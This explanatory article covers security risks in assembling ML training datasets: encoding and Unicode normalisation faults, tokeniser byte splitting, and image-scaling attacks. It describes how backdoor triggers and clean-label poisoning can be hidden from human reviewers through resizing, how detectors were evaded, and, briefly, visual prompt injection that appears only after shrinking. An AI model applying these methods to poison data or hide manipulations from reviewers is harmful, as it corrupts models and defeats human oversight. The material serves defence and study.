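# Security risks in assembling training datasets: encoding, preprocessing and annotation

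## What dataset assembly is and how a design analysis finds its risks

Dataset assembly turns raw data into a form a learning algorithm can use. It includes decoding files, cleaning and transforming the data, filtering out unsuitable examples, attaching labels, and splitting what remains into training and test sets. The algorithm derives the model's rules from examples, so the model cannot learn a distinction that assembly removes and may mistakenly learn a stray pattern that assembly introduces.

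Preprocessing means the automatic transformations in dataset assembly, such as resizing images or splitting text into pieces. Annotation means attaching labels, ratings or preferences to examples, which either people or other models can do. Both affect security as well as engineering quality, because someone who can change the examples can change how the finished model behaves without changing its code.

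### From raw file to training example

Suppose a team wants to train a model to distinguish dogs from cats, and one of the raw files is a phone photograph of a dog. The file is a JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail, so some information is lost before assembly begins. The file also carries metadata, or information about the picture, such as the camera model and the date. Software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels becomes 36 million numbers.

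Many image models accept only a small fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing software therefore computes a new grid of about 150,000 numbers, roughly one for every 240 in the original. Normalisation usually follows. The software replaces each value x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the dataset's average and σ its standard deviation, which puts all pictures on a similar numerical scale. A filter drops duplicates and damaged files. Someone looks at the picture and labels it "dog". Finally the team puts the example into the training set, from which the algorithm learns, the validation set, used to tune the algorithm's settings, or the test set, held back to estimate performance on new data. The order of these steps varies between projects. Labelling can be an enormous job. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,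 reports that the image collection ImageNet holds over 14 million pictures that people labelled individually.

Text is processed differently. Suppose a translation system's training data pairs the Spanish sentence "Mi papá está en la cocina" with "My dad is in the kitchen". Unicode, the modern standard for storing text, has codes for accented letters, but the older ASCII standard does not. If a cleaning script converts the Spanish to ASCII by dropping the accents, "papá" becomes "papa", which means potato, and "está" (is) becomes "esta" (this). The English sentence stays the same, so the system trains on a mismatched pair.

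McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues trace this route for Google's neural translation system in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020). The raw text came from sources including Wikipedia and news sites. Assembly paired sentences in two languages, and a segmentation model then split words into shorter "wordpieces" and added a special character to the start of each word. The resulting pairs went into a training set and a test set. Language systems generally replace each such piece, called a token, with a number from a fixed list, so the learning algorithm receives numbers instead of letters.

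In both cases, the risk is to encoding integrity, which means that the encoded data still carry the distinctions that matter for the task, without added bias or tampering. Those distinctions vary by task. A dog remains recognisable in an image 224 pixels across, while a small fracture on an X-ray might not. Losing accents makes translation worse but would barely affect a program that only counts words.

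### Accidents and attacks

The accents were lost by accident, but someone can also manipulate training data deliberately to change what a model learns, which is called data poisoning. Lohn gives the simplest case, in which a data collector relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet", so that a model trained on it is more likely to make the same mistake. This is a label-only attack because the picture is unchanged. Lohn thinks such swaps may be too easy to detect, and describes a subtler demonstration in which researchers left every label correct but made nearly invisible changes to pictures of frogs. The model trained on those pictures classified planes as frogs.

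A backdoor is behaviour planted by an attacker during training that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In one demonstration that Lohn describes, people fooled a facial recognition system by wearing a particular pair of eyeglasses, which served as the trigger. In another, rare letter combinations such as "cf" controlled whether a language model rated a review as positive or negative. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because the behaviour does not appear if the test set lacks the trigger.

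McGraw and colleagues also distinguish accidents from attacks. Some of the risks they describe come from an attacker's intentional actions. Others come from design flaws that well-meaning engineers introduce, which an attacker can also exploit. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), the research group behind that analysis, said in slides from 2023 that a security risk does not always need an attacker.

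Deliberate tampering can be harder to detect than an accidental fault. A faulty script tends to affect every example of a kind, such as every accented word, and comparing the text before and after cleaning would expose it. An attacker can choose a handful of examples to alter, leave the dataset's averages unchanged, and adapt to any checks the team is known to run.

### Who could interfere

Few teams assemble data alone. Lohn lists student researchers and technology company employees among those who find, filter and clean data for others to build on, and names spies, hackers and disgruntled insiders as people who might corrupt it. Teams also share preprocessing code. According to Lohn, Google's engineers found in 2016 that a neural network could cut the code behind Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500, but those 500 lines depend on TensorFlow, a public library of 2.5 million lines.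 People at different points in this chain can change different things.

| Who | Inputs | Labels | Code, filters and splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Their own uploads or web pages | Captions and tags on their own uploads | Only by contributing code to a shared library |
| Annotator | Usually none | The items on their own work list | Usually none |
| Contractor | Whatever they collect or clean for the client | Whatever their staff label, sometimes the whole dataset | Their own filters and quality checks, which the client may never see |
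| Insider | Anything their access permits | Anything their access permits | Potentially all of it, including which examples go into the test set |

McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and to what extent. An attacker may have more control over a smaller fraction. One annotator among a thousand who share the work equally controls 0.1% of the labels and none of the pictures. A stranger who posts pictures online may control an even smaller share of the dataset, but chooses every pixel in that share. An insider with access to the splits can keep evidence of an attack out of the test set, which neither the annotator nor the stranger can do.

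### The Berryville analysis of 2020

BIML published its analysis in January 2020. The method comes from software security, where Gary McGraw, the group's co-founder, had worked for decades. An architectural risk analysis starts from a system's design rather than a list of known break-ins. The analysts draw the system as a set of parts with information flowing between them, then consider what could go wrong at each part. McGraw and colleagues contrast this with the older habit of fixing bugs one at a time after somebody has exploited them.

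The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning divides a generic machine learning system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (which runs the trained model on new inputs) and outputs. It identifies 78 risks across them. In its slides, the institute counts 13 for raw data, eight for dataset assembly and seven for datasets, so more than a third of the risks concern data before any learning begins. This fits the group's view that data are the most important thing to consider when securing such a system.

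Encoding integrity is the first of the eight assembly risks. McGraw and colleagues write that encoding problems may already exist in the raw data, and that preprocessing can introduce new ones or make the old ones worse. Their example is the conversion of Spanish text from Unicode to ASCII. They add that bias in processing raw data has ethical consequences, and a companion entry under raw data mentions facial recognition systems that learn racist patterns from badly designed datasets. Related entries cover lossy image compression and metadata. For example, if all the dog pictures are high-resolution stock photographs and most of the cat pictures are internet memes, a model that receives the camera's metadata can use it to separate the two without using the image content.

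These three examples involve different faults. The Spanish accents were lost, the camera metadata should never have been included, and the fault in the facial recognition case was in whose faces the collectors gathered. Someone who checks only for lost detail would miss the second and third.

The next entry, on annotation, makes three barely related points. The first is that an attacker can introduce their own bias into a system by interfering directly with how a team tags its data. (A later entry, on datasets, gives the example of a malicious supervisor who has every tank in a satellite photograph counted as two.) The second is that a system trained on examples that are "too specific" will not generalise well, meaning it will not perform well on data outside its training set. The third is that much of the human effort in machine learning goes into cleaning, deleting and organising data.

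That remark describes a fault that involves no attacker, and McGraw and colleagues give no example or citation for it. It belongs under annotation because the people who choose and describe examples also decide how varied the training data is. If every picture labeled "dog" shows a dog on a lawn, each label is correct, but the dataset still represents dogs poorly. Elsewhere in the analysis, McGraw and colleagues cite the well-known husky-and-wolf classifier, which in fact detected snow.

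Over-specific examples are easy to confuse with overfitting. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples so closely that it works almost as a lookup table. A model trained on pictures of dogs on lawns may instead have learned a general rule, "animal on grass", that happens to hold throughout the dataset. A held-back test set will usually expose memorisation, but it will not expose the lawn rule if its pictures come from the same gardens. McGraw and colleagues warn that evaluation data can resemble training data too closely to be useful.

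The analysis also lists the ten risks that its authors consider most important, with data poisoning second, overfitting eighth and encoding integrity ninth. They count overfitting as a security risk because, they argue, overfit models are particularly easy to attack, since an attacker need only move a short distance from a training example to find an input that the model gets wrong. They include encoding integrity because of the metadata problem, in which a model appears to solve the real task but ignores it. No other assembly risk, including annotation, appears in the top ten, although the poisoning entry explicitly covers manipulation during assembly.

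The remaining six assembly risks are normalisation that distorts the data or destroys the feature of interest; careless division into training, validation and test sets; surprising treatment of combined sensor readings; filters that an attacker has learned to exploit; deliberate tampering with the division into sets; and weak sources of randomness. McGraw and colleagues list just two controls for all eight risks. One is specific to sensors, and the other is a general sanity check on ranges, probabilities and similar properties, to catch anomalies before they enter a dataset. This check would catch a corrupted file, but it would probably pass "papa", an ordinary Spanish word, and it would also pass a fighter jet labelled "passenger jet".

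### What changed for language models

In January 2024 BIML published a second analysis, which covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It adapts the earlier 78 risks to these models and lists 81 (Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, *BIML Results*). McGraw explained the reasoning behind it to the editor Rik Farrow in *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024).

In the 2020 analysis, the engineer assembled the data and could inspect the result. In the 2024 diagram, the company that built the model runs a "black box" containing dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. BIML assigns 23 of its 81 risks to that box, and Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that the lack of visibility is the root of more than a quarter of the total. A hospital that builds on a commercial language model, for example, cannot check how the developer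 filtered the training text. McGraw proposes regulation that would require developers to disclose what went into a model.

Annotation has also moved to a later stage of training. In the long first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which nobody needs to label. During fine-tuning, according to McGraw, somebody has to act as an "oracle" and specify what a good output looks like. The first stage still depends on assembly, since someone decides which text to collect and how to clean it, but McGraw considers the datasets too big to check.

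When asked about encoding integrity, McGraw connected it with tokenisation and with embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers the model can compute with. Language models learn much of this encoding during training, and he expects the result to be "nonhuman in very interesting ways". This weakens a control from the 2020 analysis, which recommended manual review of how a system represents its data. A reviewer can notice the missing accents in a table of Spanish words, but cannot read learned lists of numbers in the same way.

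The top risk on the new list of ten was a minor entry in 2020, when McGraw and colleagues noted that Google Translate had reportedly been trained on its own published translations. By 2024 they were calling the problem recursive pollution. Faulty model output reaches the internet, developers collect it as training data, and later models learn from the errors. This too can happen without an attacker. Duo's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'* quotes McGraw comparing recursive pollution to the feedback between a guitar and an amplifier.

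### What a design analysis can establish

A design analysis helps people see where to look for risks. An engineer who works through the nine components will examine the accent-stripping script, the camera metadata and the test split before anything has failed, and may find faults that no attacker has yet exploited. Most of the risks that McGraw and colleagues list for their generic system carry over to specific ones. Their expectation that these risks will "almost certainly" apply in any specific system is a little too strong, since a system with a single source of text has no sensors to combine.

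The method cannot show how likely a fault is or how much harm it would do. McGraw and colleagues rank the risks within each component and choose their top ten by judgement, without frequencies or measured damage. Encoding integrity's ninth place therefore reflects the opinion of four experienced people in 2020, and is not evidence that lost accents are rarer or less harmful than poisoning.

*Threat Model Thursday*, a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, welcomed the analysis as an important step but found that its risks overlap and differ in kind: some are things an attacker could do, some are things that go wrong, and some are the consequences. The reviewer thought "encoding integrity" was an odd name for what seemed to be a matter of data selection, which is a fair complaint given how many different faults the heading covers. The review concluded that the document was "an analysis, rather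 than an analytic tool", and pointed out that one could test whether engineers find it usable.

Later work has tried to supply the missing numbers. *FRAME* (2025) offers an automated risk assessment for attacks on machine learning systems, intended for system owners without expertise in such attacks. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) combines a model of the system with diagrams of attacks and defences, and scores each weakness for exploitability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws. Exploitability measures how easily an attacker could use a weakness, not how often attackers will. Both methods also assume an attacker, so neither would score an accidental error such as the script that turns fathers into potatoes.

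The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) doubts that a single measure of AI security is available. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that present benchmarks do not measure security and recommends good assurance processes in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the field had not settled what it would mean to measure the security of an AI system. The likelihood and severity of particular faults in dataset assembly have to be estimated from proofs, experiments and audits of real datasets.

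## What can be proved about information lost or altered in preprocessing

Preprocessing turns each raw input into an output, and the model receives only the output. A collision occurs when two different inputs produce the same output. If those inputs have different correct labels, no model can tell them apart, however large it is or however much data it is trained on. Such collisions set a minimum error rate that can be calculated without training a model.

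### The lowest possible error

Take one particular output and consider all the inputs that produce it. Let q be the chance that such an input has label A, and 1 − q the chance that it has label B. A model that always answers A is wrong with probability 1 − q, and a model that always answers B is wrong with probability q. A model that answers A with some probability p is wrong with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

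which always lies between those two values. The error on this output is therefore at least min(q, 1 − q), the smaller of the two. If 90% of the inputs behind an output have label A, every model gets at least 10% of them wrong. At an even split the minimum is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The minimum error for a whole dataset is the average of these values, weighted by how often each output occurs. If 4% of examples have outputs whose labels are evenly split and the rest have no conflicting labels, no model can get below 2% error. More training data would help a model estimate q accurately but would not lower the minimum.

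Many collisions are harmless. Converting text to lower case merges "Dog" and "dog", but if both have the same label, then q is 1 and the minimum error is 0. Whether a collision does harm depends on the task and on what else the model receives. The accent-stripping script described earlier turns "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato), but a model that receives the whole sentence can usually infer which word was meant. The bound applies to the entire input, so the surrounding words can move q close to 0 or 1.

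### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, which people write in base 16 after "U+". The letter n is U+006E and ñ is U+00F1. An encoding called UTF-8 turns each code point into one to four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The 128 ASCII characters take one byte each and all others take two or more, so n becomes the byte 6E and ñ becomes the two bytes C3 B1. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) report in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that 98.5% of websites use UTF-8.

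UTF-8 is reversible, so converting text to bytes loses no information. However, not every sequence of bytes is valid, because the first byte of a character determines how many more must follow and which values they can take. For example, the byte B1 on its own does not represent any character.

Some characters also have more than one code. The letter é can be encoded as a single code point, U+00E9, or as a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. Normalisation converts all occurrences to one version. It is unrelated to the normalisation of pixel values. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look different, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary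 2.

| Form | Rule | é | 10² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Split characters into canonical parts | e + accent | 10² |
| NFC | Split, then recombine | é | 10² |
| NFKD | Split, and also replace compatibility variants | e + accent | 102 |
| NFKC | Split, replace variants, then recombine | é | 102 |

### Three changes to text

Spanish "año" means year and "ano" means anus. The four Unicode normalization forms keep these words distinct because they all preserve the tilde, either inside ñ or as a separate mark. Accent folding merges them by splitting ñ into n and a tilde and then deleting the tilde. Suppose that in a collection of one-word search queries, 95% of the folded "ano" entries were originally "año". Any system that guesses the original word from the folded text alone will be wrong on at least 5% of those entries. A later filter that removes pages containing rude words may also discard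 pages with the New Year greeting "feliz año nuevo", which folding turns into "feliz ano nuevo".

The two encodings of é cause the opposite problem, in which preprocessing loses nothing but one word has two representations. "Café" ends in the bytes C3 A9 when é is a single code point, and in 65 CC 81 when it is an e with a combining accent. Software that compares bytes treats these as different words and counts them separately. It also misses duplicates, so one copy of a document could go into the training set and the other into the test set, which would inflate the model's test results. NFC fixes this by deliberately creating a collision between inputs that should have the same label anyway. Joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised, so a team that builds examples from fragments should normalise after joining them.

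NFKC turns "10²" into "102", so a textbook line that reads "10² = 100" becomes the false equation "102 = 100" in the training data. It also replaces ¼ with 1, a fraction slash and 4, so "1¼" becomes "11⁄4", or eleven quarters. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they may remove distinctions that matter to the text's meaning.

NFKC is still useful. It merges the half-width and full-width versions of Japanese katakana characters, which search engines should usually treat alike. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern, and NFC for general text. A training dataset that mixes account names with mathematics may need both forms.

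### How tokenisers split bytes

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Older tokenisers often used whole words, and had to drop any word missing from the vocabulary or replace it with a placeholder. Using a placeholder causes a severe collision, since all the rare surnames and drug names missing from the vocabulary become the same token.

Byte-level tokenisers can represent any text because their vocabulary starts with all 256 possible bytes. A common way to build the rest of the vocabulary is to find the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, merge them into a new token, and repeat. Frequent English words end up as single tokens. The procedure ignores character boundaries, which makes no difference to English because each ASCII character is one byte.

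In some scripts, a tokeniser can split a single character. The Devanagari letter अ consists of the bytes E0 A4 85, and many other letters in that script begin with E0 A4. Firestone and colleagues show that one of OpenAI's tokenisers cuts अ into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85, neither of which is a character. In their Serbian example, Alibaba's Qwen3 tokeniser cuts only between characters.

Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing a fragment that is not valid UTF-8 by itself can produce ill-formed UTF-8. The model can output such a fragment, for example E0 A4, with nothing else. The result also covers "byte-fallback" tokenisers, which use complete characters where they can and single bytes for anything else, since half of the 256 possible bytes are not characters by themselves. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 3 have byte-level tokenisers, while Mistral's models and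 Gemma 1 to 3 use byte fallback.

Tokenising does not itself lose information, since software that joins all the tokens and then decodes the bytes recovers the original text exactly. But decoding the pieces separately can damage the text. Firestone and colleagues take a Sanskrit word of twelve tokens, decode the first five and the last seven separately, and join the results. The cut falls inside the letter न, which is replaced by "�", the character that software substitutes for invalid bytes. Since different broken letters can all become "�", this is also a collision. A team that cuts long documents into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and converts each block back to text could damage its data in this way.

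Several programs that run language models, including vLLM and SGLang, had this bug when they displayed text as the model produced it. Firestone and colleagues also found it in SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar. In a test of 100 examples that required a single emoji as the answer, a version that worked with characters crashed every time, while one that worked with bytes never crashed and got 62% of the answers right. The proof establishes only that ill-formed output is possible. How often it occurs depends on the script, the vocabulary and the software.

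### How resizing can let an attacker replace a picture

Shrinking an image always discards information, and attackers can exploit the way some methods do this. In an image-scaling attack, a picture looks like one thing at full size and another after resizing, so an annotator might see a cat while the model receives an image of a dog.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the attack as an optimisation problem. Let S be the source image that people should see, T the small target image that the model should receive, and Δ the change to the source. The attacker looks for the Δ that minimises

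‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, which the attacker keeps small so that nobody notices them. The condition requires every pixel of the reduced image to be within a small distance ε of the target. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the model or the rest of the training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) uses this method to hide a backdoor's trigger from people who inspect the training images at full size.

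The attack works because many resizing methods leave most of the image unused. The software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window on the original, then moves the window by a distance equal to the scaling ratio, β. If the window's width, σ, is smaller than β, there are gaps between window positions, and for a square image the software uses at most (σ/β)² of the pixels.

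When an image is reduced from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, β is 4 and each new pixel replaces a block of 16. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each block, so it uses only 50,176 of the original 802,816 pixels. Plain bilinear resizing has a window two pixels wide, so it uses four of the 16 pixels in each block. Area averaging takes the mean of all 16.

Suppose that a block has the value 100 throughout and the attacker wants the reduced pixel to be 200. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker needs to change only one pixel in the block. With area averaging, the attacker must add 1,600 to the block's total, and since each pixel can rise by no more than 155, at least 11 of the 16 have to change. With that many pixels changed, the target is likely to be visible in the full-size picture.

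Quiring and colleagues examined the resizing code in three widely used libraries. In the versions they studied, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear window two pixels wide whatever the ratio, so larger reductions left wider gaps of unread pixels. Pillow widened the window as the ratio increased. All three libraries offered area averaging, which Quiring and colleagues recommend where blurring does not interfere with the task. The attacks they designed against area averaging always produced the target image but overwrote much of the source image.

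The other defence from Quiring and colleagues works with any resizing method. It replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of a window of surrounding pixels, so an attacker has to alter about half the pixels in the window to control the result. They claim that this prevents every variant of the attack, but their proof about the median filter covers only windows that do not overlap, and they rely on experiments for those that do. Prevention also leaves the manipulated pictures in the dataset, so a team that relies on it may never learn that somebody tampered with its data.

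### What averaging still erases

According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), area scaling addresses the root cause of these attacks because it no longer ignores any pixels. But it can still erase distinctions between images, because it averages pixel values. For example, two neighbouring pixels with values (100, 100) form a flat grey patch and two with values (150, 50) form a sharp edge, yet both pairs have an average of 100. If the task is to find edges, averaging maps inputs with different labels to the same value.

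Any method of shrinking images maps some different images to the same result. A block of 16 greyscale pixels, for example, can take 256¹⁶ forms, but the single pixel that replaces it can take only 256. The choice of method only determines which images become identical, and ideally these are images that the task does not need to distinguish.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) constructs such collisions for the resizers of real vision-language models, which take an image and text together. The work builds on image-scaling attacks, which change what the model receives while the full-size picture appears the same. Here, the full-size picture changes visibly, but the model receives exactly the same input.

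The method depends on how the resizers under study store their weights. They use whole numbers, so the calculation before the final rounding is exact. Some patterns of pixel changes add up to exactly zero in the result. The set of all such patterns is the null space of the calculation.

One of these patterns is (1, −3, 3, −1). It works for a twofold reduction with the wider, smoothed version of bilinear resizing, which computes each new pixel in a row as (a + 3b + 3c + d)/8 from four neighbouring pixels a, b, c and d. Adding 20 times the pattern to (100, 100, 100, 100) gives (120, 40, 160, 80). The weighted sum is 120 + 120 + 480 + 80 = 800, and 800/8 is 100, the same as before. The window moves two pixels at a time, so adjacent windows each cover half of the pattern, and the changes cancel out there too. The pattern also works for bicubic resizing, a smoother method that many of these models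 use.

Cakiroglu and colleagues repeat the pattern across chosen rows to draw horizontal bands that a person can see but the resizer removes. One image has two bands and its partner has three, so the question "How many bands are there?" has a different correct answer for each. After resizing, the two arrays of numbers are identical, bit for bit.

### Why accuracy is exactly one half

Suppose a model has to judge the statement "there are three bands". It receives the same data for both images, so it accepts the statement with the same probability p for each. It is right about the image with three bands with probability p, and right about the image with two bands with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy is (p + 1 − p)/2, which is one half for any model. This is the earlier error bound with q = 1/2.

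If a share κ of the pairs in a collection are such collisions, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − κ/2. For example, if κ is 10%, accuracy is at most 95%. Longer reasoning or an instruction to look again does not help, because the model still has the same numbers to work with. The proof assumes that the model receives the image in no other form, such as a second copy at higher resolution.

The match has to be exact. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if two outputs differ at all, some rule can distinguish them. They also tried 72 patterns calculated with fractions and then rounded, but about 1% of the resized values still differed, and none of the patterns produced a collision. This makes the error bound less informative for ordinary photographs. Two photographs will rarely match in every bit after resizing, because random noise from the camera sensor usually makes them differ. The provable minimum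 error for a photograph collection may therefore be close to zero, even if shrinking has left so little of a small fracture that no real model would learn to find it.

### Which resizers allow the construction

Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that every downscaler of this type has whole-number patterns that cancel out, provided the image is wide enough. However, a pattern with an entry larger than 255 does not fit into an ordinary image, because two pixel values can differ by at most 255. They checked 20 configurations, each pairing a published model's bicubic resizer with a stated input and output size. The construction was possible in 17 and impossible in the other three.

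| Reduction | Configurations | Largest entry in the pattern | Construction possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 11 | 3 | Yes |
| 3× | 3 | 13 | Yes |
| 4× | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 6× | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1.5× | 2 | At least 1.6 trillion | No |
| 2.5× | 1 | About 18,000 or more | No |

Of the 20, only these 17 have whole-number ratios. Four of the 20 use image sizes other than the model's default, so their results describe those settings rather than the models as people normally run them. "Impossible" means only that this particular construction cannot work, and two images can still collide when the resizer rounds its results.

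Cakiroglu and colleagues then tested the construction on complete preprocessing systems. All 45 pairs built for three models collided, and none of 147 control attempts did. Area averaging did not prevent collisions. At whole-number ratios it is equivalent to Pillow's box filter, for which the pattern (1, −1) is enough to produce a collision. For example, (100, 100) and (150, 50) differ by 50 times that pattern and have the same average. A defence that stops attackers from hiding one image inside another can therefore fail to prevent this kind of loss.

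### When annotators see more than the model

Annotators often work with full-size images, while the model trains on reduced ones. An annotator correctly labels an image with three bands "3" and its partner with two bands "2", but the two images become identical when reduced. The training set then contains two identical inputs with contradictory labels, and the best a model can do is learn how common each label is.

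When annotators label the original pictures and preprocessing then removes or alters what they saw, the labels match the originals but contradict the training data. A reviewer who looks only at the training data may blame careless annotators. To find the cause, the reviewer has to compare the image before and after preprocessing. Teams can also show annotators the reduced version and let them answer "cannot tell". That would expose many image-scaling attacks, because annotators would see the image that appears only after scaling.

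A check that uses only the reduced image cannot detect a collision, because it must return the same result for both members of a pair. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested this kind of check on 1,280 ordinary test items, using a score calculated from the preprocessed image that was meant to predict when the model needed another attempt. It brought no measurable improvement. The proof implies that any remedy must go back to the original image, but doing so does not guarantee success. Giving the model a sharper crop from the centre of the image improved its accuracy on 13 of the 80 constructed pairs tested, reduced it on seven and made no difference on 60.

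The constructed pairs do not show how often detail removed in preprocessing causes ordinary errors. None of the 200 images that Cakiroglu and colleagues took from existing benchmarks had an original size that gave a whole-number ratio. After they resized the images to a suitable size, 48 could hold the pattern at the strength used in the main tests, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. An attacker could choose a suitable size, but one will seldom occur by chance. Saving a finished image as a JPEG can also destroy the collision. Cakiroglu and colleagues say researchers would have to search through real failures to find out how many natural errors have this cause.

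## Experiments on attacks through image resizing, text encoding and tokenisers

An attacker can exploit preprocessing either before a model is trained or when it is used. A training-time attack, a form of data poisoning, alters the data the model learns from. A use-time attack alters only an input to the finished model. Results for one kind of attack may not hold for the other, because a use-time input only has to mislead the model once, while a poisoned example has to affect what the model learns despite thousands of clean ones.

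### Poisoned pictures hidden by resizing

Quiring and Rieck ran the first test of data poisoning combined with image-scaling attacks. They considered two kinds of attacker. A contractor who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor openly and only has to hide the trigger in images submitted later. An insider who can change the training data but not the training process has to hide the manipulation in the training images.

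Quiring and Rieck ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and frogs. Because the model took inputs of 32 by 32 pixels, they first enlarged the pictures to 256 by 256 so that the software would have to shrink them. They trained on 40,000 pictures and resized them with TensorFlow's default bilinear method. When it shrinks a picture eightfold in each dimension, this method uses at most four of every 64 pixels, and the other 60 can still show the original scene.

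The backdoor experiment added a black square to the lower-left corner of some training pictures and changed their labels to the attacker's chosen class. This was repeated for each of the ten classes. Once 5% of the training data (about 2,000 pictures) had the square, the model assigned almost every test picture with the square to the chosen class. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Hiding the square with a scaling attack, either in the test pictures alone or in the training pictures as well, did not lower the attack success rate.

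The square contrasts strongly with its surroundings, so hiding it left unusual noise in that corner of the full-size picture. Quiring and Rieck thought a quick audit would miss this noise, but they judged this from example pictures and did not test human reviewers. Anyone comparing pictures with labels would also find a ship labelled "frog", however well the attacker had hidden the square.

The clean-label version of the attack avoids this problem. The attacker picks one picture, say of a dog, that the trained model should classify as a cat, then blends a faint copy of it into many cat pictures and leaves their "cat" labels unchanged. Each pixel of the blend has the value 0.3z + 0.7x, where z is the pixel value from the dog picture and x the value from the cat picture, so a dog pixel of 200 and a cat pixel of 100 give 130. A reviewer might notice the faint dog, so the attacker hides it with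 a scaling attack. The full-size picture then shows only the cat, and the dog appears after resizing.

Quiring and Rieck tested this attack on 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes. It succeeded more often as they added more altered pictures, and hiding the blend reduced its success only slightly. Here the manipulation was invisible even on close inspection, because the attack spread it thinly over the whole picture. However, the attack is less useful than a backdoor, because the model misclassifies one chosen picture instead of any picture with the trigger.

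### What two detectors missed

Quiring and Rieck also tested two methods of detecting scaling attacks. Both shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. The two versions should look similar if nobody has tampered with the picture. One method compares the number of pixels at each brightness level, and the other compares the average distance from the centre of the pixels at each level.

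Neither method reliably detected the backdoor, because a small square hardly affects measurements of the whole picture. They did better on the clean-label attack. With a false-alarm rate of 1% on clean pictures, the brightness method caught 94.5% of the altered ones and the distance method 48.2%. Quiring and Rieck then adapted the attack so that resizing preserved the overall distribution of brightness. Detection rates fell sharply, and the attack remained almost as successful as before.

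Even the 94.5% result would take a lot of work to act on. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a collection of a million clean pictures would give reviewers 10,000 false alarms to check.

The experiments were small, using one simple model and enlarged pictures that contained no real fine detail, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a large model trained on ordinary photographs. Quiring and Rieck did not apply any defence that looks for poisoning after the pictures have shrunk. However, they did not try to design an efficient trigger, and a more careful attacker might need far fewer than 5% of the pictures.

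### How an outsider could learn the settings

A scaling attack requires knowledge of the resizing method and input size. Quiring and Rieck considered it plausible that an insider, or someone who trains the model, would know both. An outsider would have to find them out. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered some of these settings from finished commercial models just by asking them questions about pictures.

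Many vision-language models cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a token. Hu and colleagues showed models six-by-six coloured grids and asked how large each grid was. When every cell filled a whole number of patches, the edges between cells lined up with the edges between patches, and the models counted badly. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at cell widths of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, all multiples of 14, which implies patches 14 pixels wide.

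GPT-4o showed no such pattern at first, because it resizes every picture to a fixed size. Hu and colleagues therefore placed the grid on a larger blank canvas. On a canvas 448 pixels wide, the drops came every 14 pixels, so the resized picture had to be 448/14 = 32 patches wide. They then resized test pictures to several candidate sizes before submitting them. Resizing to 512 pixels changed the answers least, which gives patches 512/32 = 16 pixels wide. They estimate that a modest version of the test costs $10 to $50.

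A team should therefore not count on keeping its input size secret. However, the grid test does not identify the resizing method, and it measures a finished model rather than the software that prepares training data, which may shrink pictures differently. Many training pipelines also crop pictures at random before resizing them, which would change the scaling ratio the attacker had planned for.

Resizing still changes what deployed systems read. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits inferred the resizing methods of several commercial systems from outside. It showed that these systems followed instructions that appeared in a picture only after they had shrunk it. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in four commercial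 models, mainly when pictures were shrunk drastically. Neither study tested dataset poisoning.

### Defences for resized pictures

Showing reviewers the resized picture would reveal both the black square and the ghostly dog. Trail of Bits recommend a similar preview for people who use finished systems. The main drawback is the time this takes. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need about 111 hours to look through 40,000.

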